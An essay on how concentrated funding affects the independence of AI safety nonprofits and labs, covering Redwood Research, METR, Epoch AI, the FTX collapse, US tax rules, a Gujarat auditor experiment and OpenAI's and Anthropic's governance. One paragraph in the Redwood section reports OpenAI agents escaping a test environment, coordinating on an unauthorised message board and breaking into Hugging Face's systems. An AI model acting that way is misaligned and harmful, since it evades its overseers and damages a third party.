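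Berger told Semafor that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He called building guardrails a natural role for philanthropy, since governments move more slowly and one would not want the labs "regulating themselves". He also said the US and British governments' AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff. These are good reasons for donors to fund this work until governments do, but they are less convincing as a defence of these particular donors, because having lab shareholders fund evaluators is closer to the self-regulation Berger wants to avoid than he suggests.

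### Redwood Research's year without grants

Redwood Research has relied on one grantmaker since its early days, when Open Philanthropy recommended giving it four grants worth $9.42 million. The grants were for general support, so Redwood could choose its own projects.

Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Part of the drop may be an accounting effect, since US nonprofits often record a grant that covers several years as revenue in the first year. But Redwood was also spending its savings, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. Its tax filing doesn't include a reason for the grants stopping. Coefficient Giving has since admitted that it was slow to recognise the growing value of technical safety research and was "playing catch-up" in 2025. If that is why Redwood had no new grants, it lost nearly all of its annual income because of one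 foundation's misjudgement.

In November 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood $36,566,000, more than twelve times what Redwood had spent in 2024. Redwood had not needed to sell anything in the meantime, because its remaining assets would have covered about two more years of spending at the 2024 rate. If they had covered only two months, it might have had to ask a lab for a contract. The UK study of charity closures likewise suggested that reserves help charities survive the gaps between grants.

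Alongside the new grant, Redwood does work that brings it close to the labs. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two researchers from METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. The agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board, according to Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*. An investigator funded by donations has less reason to please OpenAI than a consultant who hopes for more business, but OpenAI still decided whom to let in.

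### METR refuses the labs' money but needs their models

METR has done more than most evaluators to avoid depending on a single donor. It lists more than a dozen sources of donations, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and employees of the trading firm Jane Street. The list doesn't include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which gave METR's predecessor about $1.5 million in 2022. METR has never accepted money from an AI company. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European Union's AI Office.

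METR has also tightened its rules on donations from AI company employees. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR would accept gifts from individual lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* page now rules out donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

The rule is expensive because METR has to compete with the labs for researchers, and Barnes described pay at AI companies as "skyrocketing". Lab employees are also among the people most likely to be both rich and interested in AI safety, so METR is turning away a large part of the expected surge in donations. The rule may not stop their money from arriving indirectly. METR accepts grants from pooled funds such as Longview's, and a lab employee could give to one without knowing that METR would benefit.

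None of these rules reduces METR's dependence on access to the labs' models. METR can't properly assess an unreleased Anthropic model without access to it, only Anthropic can provide that access, and Anthropic can refuse. By these three conditions, which come from resource dependence theory, Anthropic has as much power over METR's work as a dominant donor would, even though it gives METR no money. The labs also give METR free use of their models, which it relies on for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

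METR has been unusually candid about the effects. Between February and March 2026, it assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without human permission. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and a good deal of private information. In return, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any company could leave any time before approving the use of its information, and METR would not reveal that it had left. Companies could also remove private information from the public report, and METR noted the removals only when it thought they mattered a great deal to its conclusions.

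METR writes that its need for good relationships with the companies affected both this design and smaller decisions. It rarely contested redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main question. Although an editor might cut such claims for the same reason with no company involved, METR mentioned these omissions while explaining how its relationships had affected the report.

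This is some of the most direct evidence that dependence can soften an AI safety nonprofit's public work, though the dependence has nothing to do with concentrated donations. It is harder to say whether this counts as mission drift. METR exists to discover and publish evidence about AI risks, and it would have had much less to publish without the companies' cooperation. The terms were also better than earlier ones because the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR stands by its conclusions. The danger is that each concession makes sense individually, and outsiders can't see the redacted material.

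### Selling to labs and becoming a company

Epoch AI accepts paid work from the companies it studies. OpenAI paid for the development of Epoch AI's best-known product, FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI did not disclose this until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a model's score on the test. Epoch AI later said its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, which gave other labs and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems reason to doubt comparisons between OpenAI's model and others.

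Epoch AI now promises to disclose any sponsorship or data access agreement with industry. It seeks full editorial control over anything it publishes, and tries to charge at least as much as a commercial consultant so that donors don't subsidise clients. It has since worked with Google DeepMind and xAI, and again with OpenAI.

A lack of donations doesn't seem to explain why Epoch AI took OpenAI's money. Coefficient Giving had given it $6.9 million in April 2023 and $4.1 million in April 2024. Epoch AI says it prefers partners who make important decisions about AI, and labs fit that description. A nonprofit with a generous funder can therefore still take commercial work because it thinks the work is worthwhile.

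Some safety nonprofits have become companies or moved their products into one. Ought, which studied how AI could help people reason, built a research assistant called Elicit and in 2023 moved it into a separate public benefit corporation, which raised money from investors. Theorem, which develops ways to prove that AI-written code does what it should, began as a research nonprofit with Coefficient Giving's support and is now a startup backed by the investor Y Combinator.

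Both had something ordinary customers might buy. A nonprofit that studies whether AI systems will deceive people has fewer options, since the most likely buyers are the labs. A funder that cares about safety won't necessarily object to a conversion. Coefficient Giving lists Theorem's conversion among examples of what philanthropy can achieve, apparently because it sees the company as a way to get safer code into wider use. By that standard, Theorem changed its form without drifting from its mission.

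### When FTX's money disappeared

FTX's collapse in November 2022 is the closest the field has come to an experiment on the sudden loss of a funder. The collapse had nothing to do with the grantees, so differences in their quality can't explain why the money stopped.

FTX's charitable arm launched the Future Fund in February 2022. The fund distributed $132 million through 262 grants in its first four months, about $32 million of it for AI safety, according to Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund*. When FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund's whole team resigned, and grantees across all causes never received about $160 million they had been promised. Grantees who had already been paid feared that a court would make them return the money.

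Early reports made AI safety's losses from FTX's collapse look larger than they were. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a New York Times count of more than $530 million that FTX and its associates had given or promised to over 70 AI organisations. Of that, $500 million was an investment in Anthropic, which had received the cash. The other organisations averaged less than half a million dollars each.

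Most grantees seem to have looked for another donor. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people the collapse had affected, and recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees change their career plans. It recorded its support for organisations separately. In at least some cases, then, the fourth link in the chain did not hold, because another foundation filled the gap instead of sales or investors. But the field came out of the crisis more dependent on Open Philanthropy than before.

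At least one grantee, Ought, became more commercial. It had received a grant from the FTX fund and spun off Elicit the year after FTX collapsed. The timing is consistent with the loss of funding pushing Ought toward commercial work, but Ought was already developing Elicit as a product before the collapse and might have formed a company anyway. There seems to be no systematic record of what happened to the other grantees, and a small research group could easily have taken on consulting work without attracting notice.

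The fund was also only nine months old. Few grantees would have had time to build their budgets around it, so most were probably less dependent on FTX than Epoch AI is on Coefficient Giving. If Coefficient Giving withdrew suddenly, no other current funder could replace it, and the organisations it supports would have more staff to pay than most FTX grantees did.

### Two large funders or one twice as big?

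Some advisers to donors argue that the field would be better off with two foundations of Coefficient Giving's present size than with one twice as large. A single programme officer's decision can now determine whether a nonprofit survives. One of these advisers recalls strategy meetings in which staff asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. The founder of Coordinal Research, who had asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million and been turned down, described the field in May 2026 as having "effectively one big funder". The founder may be biased by the rejection, and the request may have deserved to fail, but with only one large funder, nobody finds out whether another expert would have approved it.

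A second funder can support good projects that the first wrongly rejects. Suppose two funders each wrongly reject 40% of good projects. If they judge independently, both will reject only $0.4^2$, or 16%, of good projects.

The argument for a single expert funder uses the same mathematics in reverse. Suppose that each funder has a 5% chance of mistakenly supporting a project that would do serious harm. With $n$ independent funders, the chance that at least one supports it is

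$$1 - 0.95^n$$

If each funder independently has a 5% chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project, the chance that at least one does so is 5% with one funder, about 10% with two and 54% with fifteen. Researchers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It matters in AI safety because research that seems protective can also help labs build more powerful models. A second funder raises the risk only modestly, so the curse is a better argument against having fifteen large foundations than against having two.

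A more practical objection is that skilled grantmakers are scarce. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites a review that found only a few dozen people making AI safety grants worldwide, many of them junior. A new foundation would probably hire some of them from Coefficient Giving, as the OpenAI Foundation did when it recruited Jacob Trefethen to lead its work on AI for disease prevention. For a few years, the field might have two weaker funders with the same assumptions. They could also duplicate each other's research or give the same nonprofit more than it needed.

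A second funder helps a nonprofit worried about drift mainly by letting it refuse the first. That benefit depends on the two funders deciding separately. Funders can avoid the unilateralist's curse by comparing notes before they approve a risky project, but if they also compare notes about which groups are difficult, a nonprofit that offends one may lose both. Berger says that Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation already compare notes.

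The source of a second funder's money also matters. The donors most able to match Good Ventures are the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, and METR's rule already excludes gifts from the founders. A nonprofit that evaluates AI labs and wants a second funder of that size may have to choose between relying on Coefficient Giving and taking money from major shareholders in the companies it evaluates.

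## Grants and payment rules that protect independence

A nonprofit that can't find a second large funder may still be able to change the terms on which it takes money from the first. It can limit one donor's share, ask for money in advance, or let someone other than the donor decide who gets it. These rules address different ways that relying on a few funders can weaken a nonprofit's commitments, so one that protects a lab from a donor's threats may do nothing for a lab whose costs have grown beyond what its donors can give.

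### The US public support test

US tax law discourages charities from relying on a few rich people. A charity whose money comes from too narrow a base is classified as a private foundation, as most family foundations are, and must pay tax on its investment income. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* describes two tests that a charity can pass to avoid this, each covering five years of support. The regulation for one of them, *Broadly, publicly supported organizations*, is meant to keep charities responsive to the public rather than to a few donors.

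The other test suits charities that rely on donations. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), they must get at least one-third of their support from governments and the general public. One person's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support, and gifts from that person's close relatives and related companies count toward the same limit. In a 1966 ruling, the IRS used a stricter cap of 1% and explained that support must not come "solely from a few individuals or families".

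If donor $i$ supplies a share $s_i$ of the total, the share that counts as public support is

$$P = \sum_i \min(s_i,\ 0.02)$$

Suppose a lab receives $10 million over five years, with $8 million from one donor and $50,000 from each of forty others. The cap is $200,000 per donor, so the smaller donors' gifts count in full, adding up to $2 million, but only $200,000 of the large donor's money counts. Countable support is therefore $2.2 million, or 22% of the total, and the lab fails the main threshold.

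The lab might still qualify under a more flexible standard for charities with at least 10% public support. It would have to show that it keeps seeking new support from the public or government. Tax officials would also consider whether its board represents the public and whether its services are open to everyone. A research institution gets credit for regularly publishing studies that scholars or the public widely use.

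Alternatively, the lab could ask to exclude the $8 million as an "unusual grant", meaning an unexpectedly large gift from a disinterested donor attracted by the charity's public support. Its total support would then be $2 million and the cap $40,000, so each of the forty donors would count for $40,000 and public support would be 80%. Yearly gifts from a founder would be hard to describe as unexpected.

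The one-third threshold allows much more dependence on a single donor than it seems to. If one donor supplies a share $s$ of a charity's support and each of the others gives less than 2%, public support is $1 - s + 0.02$, so the charity passes as long as $s$ is no more than about 68.7%. A charity with ten equal donors fails, because only 2% from each donor counts and its public support is therefore 20%.

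| Donors | Herfindahl index by payer | Public support | One-third threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gives 80%, forty give 0.5% each | 0.64 | 22% | Fails |
| One gives 68%, 320 give 0.1% each | 0.46 | 34% | Passes |
| Ten give 10% each | 0.10 | 20% | Fails |
| Twenty give 5% each | 0.05 | 40% | Passes |

The charity with one dominant donor passes the test, but the charity with ten equal donors fails, even though it could lose any one of them and keep 90% of its budget. The test is better at detecting a lack of small donors than the presence of a powerful donor. In one of the regulation's examples, two donors supply 77% of an orchestra's countable support and a local fundraising body supplies the rest. The orchestra still qualifies because it has 27% public support, a representative board and a fundraising campaign.

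The 2% cap doesn't apply to money from another public charity. If the large donor gives the $8 million to a public charity that then chooses to give it to the lab, all of it counts as public support, and the lab's public support rises from 22% to 100%. The cap still applies if the donor earmarked the money for the lab, openly or by implication. Implied earmarking can be hard to identify when the donor and the charity know each other well. Musk gave to OpenAI partly through donor-advised funds, where the donor recommends the grants. If tax officials treat the fund as the giver, a lab can appear broadly supported while one person effectively decides how much it gets.

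The rule is also weakest when a lab is young, because for its first five years a charity only has to show that it can reasonably expect to meet the requirement. OpenAI was less than two years old in the summer of 2017, when Musk was supplying most of its cash and bargaining for control.

The rule mainly burdens charities near the threshold. For every extra dollar from a donor who is already over the cap, such a charity needs almost 50 cents from small donors to keep its status. This gives it a reason to seek more donors, but also to spend money on fundraising or turn down a useful gift.

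### Limits that nonprofits and donors set themselves

A nonprofit can adopt a stricter limit of its own. If no donor may supply more than a share $m$ of the budget, then

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2 \le m\sum_i s_i = m$$

Limiting each donor to 50% of a nonprofit's funding guarantees the equivalent of at least two equal donors, and a 20% limit guarantees the equivalent of at least five. Such a limit directly addresses the first link, the concentration of money in a few hands. It also helps with the second, since a smaller loss of funding is easier to make up.

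There is little evidence that such limits protect a mission. The closest evidence is Xu and colleagues' tentative finding that money from other donors weakened sponsors' influence over Chinese corporate foundations. That benefit may have depended on who the other donors were, and METR bans money from frontier lab employees because of the same concern.

A strict limit on the share of income a nonprofit can take from one donor can make a shortage of money worse. Suppose OpenAI had adopted a 50% limit in 2017, when Musk complained of supplying 70% of the cash. Other donors gave $30 of every $100, so OpenAI could have accepted only $30 from Musk. Its income would have fallen by 40% just as the founders were planning to buy far more computing power. They might have depended less on Musk, but they would have had a stronger reason to seek investors.

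A large donor can limit its share of a nonprofit's funding by offering to match other people's gifts. A dollar-for-dollar match works like a 50% limit. It also gives small donors more influence, because each of their gifts brings in an equal amount from the large donor. This protects the mission if the small donors care more about safety than the large donor does, but undermines it if they work for the labs the nonprofit evaluates.

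Matching offers also have a credibility problem. A donor who badly wants an evaluator to survive will probably pay even if nobody else gives, and a nonprofit that expects this has little reason to look for other donors. If the donor withholds the money, it may force an organisation whose work it values to close.

### Unrestricted grants, reserves and endowments

Paying a grant in advance reduces the donor's power even if the organisation finds no new donors. A donor who has already paid five years of funding without conditions has little influence over the organisation until it needs more money. This weakens the third link, in which funders withdraw or set conditions.

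The philanthropist MacKenzie Scott has given billions of dollars, mostly as large single gifts that nonprofits may spend as they choose. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, which studies foundations, surveyed recipients over three years. Most said the gifts had strengthened their finances, and few reported that other funders had pulled back because of them. This counts against the worry that a sudden large gift will drive away a nonprofit's other supporters or leave it struggling when the money runs out.

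The surveys are weaker evidence about mission. The recipients were describing the effects of a gift they were grateful for, and Scott's team had chosen them partly because they seemed well run. Without a comparison to similar nonprofits that received nothing, it is hard to know how much they would have improved anyway. Scott also already supported their missions, so her unconditional gifts rarely tested whether they would have resisted a donor who wanted something else.

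Unrestricted grants can still stop, as Redwood Research's did, and a nonprofit then has to live on its reserves. The time they buy depends on the gap they have to fill:

$$\text{years} = \frac{\text{reserves}}{\text{spending} - \text{remaining income}}$$

The hypothetical lab gets $40 million of its $50 million budget from one donor. If that donor leaves, a reserve of $20 million lasts six months. If the lab can cut its spending to $30 million, the same reserve lasts a year. A lab with long contracts for computing power can't make that cut, so it needs larger reserves than an evaluator whose main cost is salaries.

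An endowment can replace a donor permanently, but it has to be large. The Code of Federal Regulations treats annual spending of 3.5% of an endowment as significant for medical research organisations. At that rate, the hypothetical lab would need about $1.14 billion to replace its donor's $40 million a year. An endowment of $83 million could cover the $2.9 million Redwood spent in 2024. That endowment would be a little over twice the size of the grant Redwood received in November 2025. A frontier lab that spent $2 billion a year would need $57 billion. Endowments are therefore a realistic way to protect small evaluators, but not to fund the training of frontier models.

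An endowment also protects managers from people who might have good reasons to object. Core, Guay and Verdi (2006), in *Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms*, found that US nonprofits with unusually large endowments for their circumstances spent less on programmes and paid their executives and directors more. This is a correlation, and a nonprofit may save heavily for sensible reasons. But a safety group that never had to raise money again could continue for decades after its research had become useless.

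Under US tax rules, a charity can fail the tests for public support if most of its income comes from an endowment given by one person. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of a public garden whose land, art and endowment all came from one donor. The garden is free and popular, and its board has no family ties to the donor. It still fails both the one-third threshold and the 10% standard, because 95% of its support comes from the endowment's investments and only 5% from members' fees. The tests are based on where the money came from, even though the donor may have no remaining power over the garden. In resource dependence theory, dependence comes from someone's ability to take the money away.

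Donors could get some of the benefits of both approaches by giving a nonprofit an endowment that it must spend within ten or fifteen years. Managers could refuse a funder's demands for most of that time, but would eventually have to show someone that their work was worth continuing. Pressure from funders would return in the last few years, so donors would need to decide on renewal well before the money ran out.

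### Pooled funds and independent regrantors

A donor can also give up some control over who receives the money. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several judges to assess the same applications. Its process works as follows:

1. Each judge estimates how valuable additional money would be to each applicant. A judge might think the first $200,000 for a project would do a great deal of good, and anything above $500,000 almost none.
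2. The judges discuss the applications and revise their estimates.
3. A computer program takes the judges in turn. On each turn it gives a small sum to the applicant that the judge values most, after allowing for what that applicant has already received.
4. The donors decide how much weight to give each judge, and make the final decision on the grants.

Suppose three judges have $1 million each to allocate. One thinks an evaluator could make excellent use of $600,000, while the other two think it should get nothing. A majority vote would reject the evaluator, but under this process its one supporter could give it the full $600,000. A nonprofit that has offended some of the judges can therefore still get funding, even with only one main funder.

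The same feature exposes the fund to the unilateralist's curse, since a single enthusiastic judge can get something harmful funded. Discussion between the judges reduces that risk but may also lead them to reject the same applicants.

In many other pooled funds, one team decides how to spend money from many donors. A nonprofit that depends on such a fund may get its budget from hundreds of people and still be afraid of offending a single programme officer. A researcher would find its funding very concentrated if they counted the fund as one payer and very diverse if they counted the fund's donors, but neither count would show who makes the decisions.

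An independent regrantor, which receives money from a donor and chooses the grantees itself, offers the most protection if the donor can't easily stop paying. Otherwise the donor can pressure the regrantor instead of the nonprofit. Using a regrantor also adds salaries and another round of applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its grants, but readers can't tell from them whether its recipients are more independent than if Tallinn had chosen them alone.

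### Paying inspectors from a common pool

Economists tested a payment rule much more rigorously in a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Since 1996, the most polluting factories had been required to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

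The system already had safeguards. An auditor could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and could lose its licence for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while the required measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all of them.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system with four parts:

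- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A common pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these repeat visits back-checks.
- In the second year, accurate auditors earned up to 52,500 rupees and inaccurate ones as little as 35,000.

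Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked some factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

| Measure | Factory pays the auditor | Common pool pays |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
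| Back-check readings of soot and dust just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Auditors paid by factories reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, while the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them, since auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) than the back-checks found.

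Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at factories under the new one. Honest firms volunteering for the experiment therefore can't explain the improvement. This is good evidence that the same inspector behaves differently depending on who pays and who checks the work.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was not significant. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations, since honest reports changed behaviour where factories expected serious penalties. The regulator threatened to close factories or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit,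 but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

### Which parts of the Gujarat system mattered?

The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because the same factories got random assignment, central payment and back-checks, and the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on one another. A factory could still look for a lenient auditor if assignment weren't random, and an auditor who faced no back-checks could take the higher fee and do no more work, or accept a bribe.

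The bonus for accuracy is a partial exception, because it began a year later. Reported pollution in the new system fell during the first year, then rose by 0.257 standard deviations when the bonus started. This suggests the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, and something else could have changed at the start of the year.

The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. They call these figures tentative because they had to assume how much harm each unit of pollution does. Two years may be too short for auditors and back-checkers to learn to cooperate.

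### A common pool for AI evaluators

Under a similar system for AI, developers would pay a compulsory fee into a pool, and a public body would assign evaluators and pay them from it. The fee would have to cover the cost of a thorough test. A second team would repeat some of the work, and evaluators who missed serious faults would get fewer assignments. This system would weaken the fifth link, in which payers use their power to soften safety checks, because a developer could no longer hire a friendlier evaluator or threaten to end a contract.

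METR's problem is access to the labs' models, which central payment alone would not have solved. Gujarat's factories were legally required to submit an audit and could lose their water and electricity if they didn't, whereas the labs METR assesses take part voluntarily. A common pool would help little without a legal right of access. With that right, even evaluators that refuse gifts from labs might accept the fees, since a lab could not withhold them as punishment.

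The small number of labs and evaluators is a harder difficulty. The Gujarat experiment drew on 42 auditing firms in its first year. If only four evaluators can test a frontier model, random assignment will send each of them back to the same lab about a quarter of the time, and their staff may hope to work there later. Fewer reports also make back-checks a weaker deterrent. If each false report has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one of $n$ will be checked is

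$$1 - 0.8^n$$

If a fifth of reports are rechecked at random, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked, but an evaluator who falsifies two has only a 36% chance. To detect falsification as reliably, a pool for AI evaluators would need to repeat a much larger share of the tests, and each test costs far more than testing a water sample.

Accuracy is also harder to define for AI evaluations than for pollution audits. Pollution auditors and back-checkers used the same equipment to measure the same thing. An AI model's dangerous abilities may appear only after skilled testers have worked on it for weeks, so two honest teams can reach different answers. A bonus for matching the back-check would penalize an evaluator who found a danger that the second team missed. Paying for faults that someone else can reproduce would be better.

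Even accurate evaluations may not make models safer if no regulator acts on them. In Gujarat, the factories least likely to be penalized by the regulator changed little. The experiment supports independent payment within a system of mandatory tests and penalties, but is much weaker evidence for a voluntary pool.

### Is public money safer?

Governments can pay for safety work without expecting a financial return. The US public support test counts government grants in full, however large they are. A charity funded entirely by one government department could therefore have 100% public support and a Herfindahl index by payer of 1, the highest possible concentration.

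The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI and data science, shows what can go wrong. Founded in 2015, it is legally an independent charity, and much of its work has been on health and the environment. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes government research money, agreed in 2024 to give the institute £100 million over five years, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*.

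In July 2025, about a year into that agreement, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the institute and told it to focus on defence and national security. BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reports that he also suggested overhauling its leadership. Holyrood's *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* reports that he acknowledged the institute was independent, but wrote that "its current reliance on public funding" made it imperative to deliver value for money.

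In August, staff complained to the Charity Commission that the institute was at risk of collapse. BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus* reports their warning that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding if it did not put defence first. The institute agreed to do more defence work. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* quotes the institute's promise to continue research on health and the environment where this "can support the government's missions" and the interests of its private funders. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her departure in September. In November, the government told the House of Lords that Kyle had been "proposing a set of changes" (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025).

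These events closely match resource dependence theory. The government supplied money that the institute could not quickly replace, and used that dependence to influence its research and leadership. The five-year agreement protected the institute less than a grant paid in advance would have, because the government still held most of the money.

But the minister was only one reason for the changes. An independent review in 2023 had already led the institute's main funder to set conditions, though UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* also recommended sustained core funding. Before Kyle's letter, the institute had reviewed more than 100 projects and decided to close, complete or spin out 78 of them, according to its accounts for the year to March 2025 (Alan Turing Institute, 2025). An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) blamed the intervention on the institute's poor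 record and suggested that some of the protesting staff were upset about losing their projects.

The earlier conditions called for fewer projects and better governance, which any responsible funder might want, and they are easier to defend as adaptation. Kyle's letter went further by specifying the subject of the work, which is easier to see as a change of purpose. Both kinds of influence appear in UKRI's 2026 *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, which found value for money "not yet satisfactory" and recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. It also recommended bringing back outside scientific advice, which an institute with a secure endowment might never have been made to do. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a further review had found "positive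 progress" on value for money by 30 November 2026.

The government did not push the institute towards commercial goals. Public money can therefore keep investors out while still exposing a nonprofit to a dominant funder whose priorities change. Those priorities may sometimes favour AI safety. In October 2026 the UK government announced another £120 million for its AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models before their release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A later minister could redirect that money as easily as Kyle redirected the Turing's. A safety nonprofit would be better protected if several governments funded it, or if one government paid several years in advance through a body that ministers could not instruct.

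## Ownership and legal controls for labs that take investors' money

A frontier lab that can't fund itself with gifts or an endowment has to decide what it can sell to investors without giving up control. It can limit their returns, sell them non-voting shares, let a nonprofit or a trust choose its directors, or give a public authority the right to enforce its promises. These measures all address the fifth link in the chain, where new payers gain power and safety commitments weaken.

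Investors may avoid a lab that limits them. In May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that "many potential investors" had declined to join its recent funding rounds because of its structure, Obsolete reports. OpenAI had a reason to stress the problem because it wanted to change that structure, and Bloomberg had reported that one of the rounds was oversubscribed. Still, a lab that badly needs money is in a poor position to insist on limits.

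### Capped returns

OpenAI first tried a limit on profit. Suppose an investor puts in an amount $I$ for a share $s$ of the lab's profits $V$, with a cap of $k$ times the investment. The investor receives

$$\min(sV,\ kI)$$

and the nonprofit gets whatever is left above the caps. With a cap of 100, a $10 million investment can return up to $1 billion. Below that limit the cap makes no difference, and the investor gains as much from each sale as an ordinary shareholder would. A cap therefore limits what investors take from an enormous success, but gives them no reason to accept a delay this year.

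A lower cap would take effect sooner, but investors who may lose everything want a large possible return. Suppose a lab succeeds with probability $p$ and is otherwise worthless, and returns are capped at $k$ times the investment. Investors then break even on average only if $pk \ge 1$, so a lab with a 5% chance of success has to offer a cap of at least 20 times the investment.

Caps can also be renegotiated whenever the lab needs more money. In the 2025 restructuring, OpenAI's nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the caps and received 26% of the shares. The table shows roughly what it exchanged, assuming investors and employees would have taken the first $250 billion under the caps.

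| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's part with caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of shares |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $50 billion | $78 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | $88 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.75 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with shares if profits are modest by these standards, but much worse if they are huge. The real caps were more complicated because some grew every year and later investors would have added to the $250 billion.

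The nonprofit also received a warrant, which entitles it to an undisclosed number of extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed. A tenfold rise in 15 years requires growth of about 17% a year, so a long pause for safety could prevent the nonprofit from getting the extra shares.

OpenAI dropped another limit in the same restructuring. It had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to its technology had excluded AGI but now include it. Like the caps, this limit would have mattered most if OpenAI had succeeded in its main aim.

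### Shares without votes

Anthropic did not cap its investors' profits, but it gave its largest investors no votes. According to its prospectus, their non-voting shares generally convert to ordinary voting shares when sold to an unconnected buyer. These sales can't end the founders' majority of the general vote, because a single special share preserves that majority no matter how many ordinary shares exist.

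Removing a backer's votes doesn't stop it from applying pressure in other ways. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares on 20 November 2026, according to Zinner. As far as its contracts allow, Broadcom could pressure Anthropic by refusing a loan or withholding equipment.

At Anthropic, the votes that investors lack go to the seven founders. If the founders came to care more about growth than safety, other shareholders couldn't outvote them, and the main internal check would be the trust that elects most of the directors.

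### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI's nonprofit still appoints the company's board partly because the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on it. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in this case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California agreed in October 2025 not to object to the restructuring, in return for a list of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out how control should work:

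1. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
2. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
3. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
4. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get.
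5. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or any serious reduction of its own rights.

The second commitment replaced a broader one. Under the old operating agreement, the mission came before profit in everything the company did. Directors now have to put the mission first only on safety and security issues. On everything else, they have to balance it against shareholders' returns. Not For Private Gain points out that lobbying seems to fall outside those issues. A decision to move computing power from safety research to a new product may or may not count as a safety and security issue.

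Shareholders have some power over the board too. A two-thirds vote can remove directors, though no more than a third of them in any twelve months. If the nonprofit holds a fraction $f$ of the votes and opposes a removal, the share of the remaining votes that the other shareholders need is

$$\frac{2/3}{1-f}$$

If votes follow shareholdings, the nonprofit's 26% stake means that 90% of the other votes would have to favour the removal, which is impossible without Microsoft. If new share sales reduced the nonprofit's stake to 10%, 74% of the other votes would be enough. The nonprofit would still choose the replacements.

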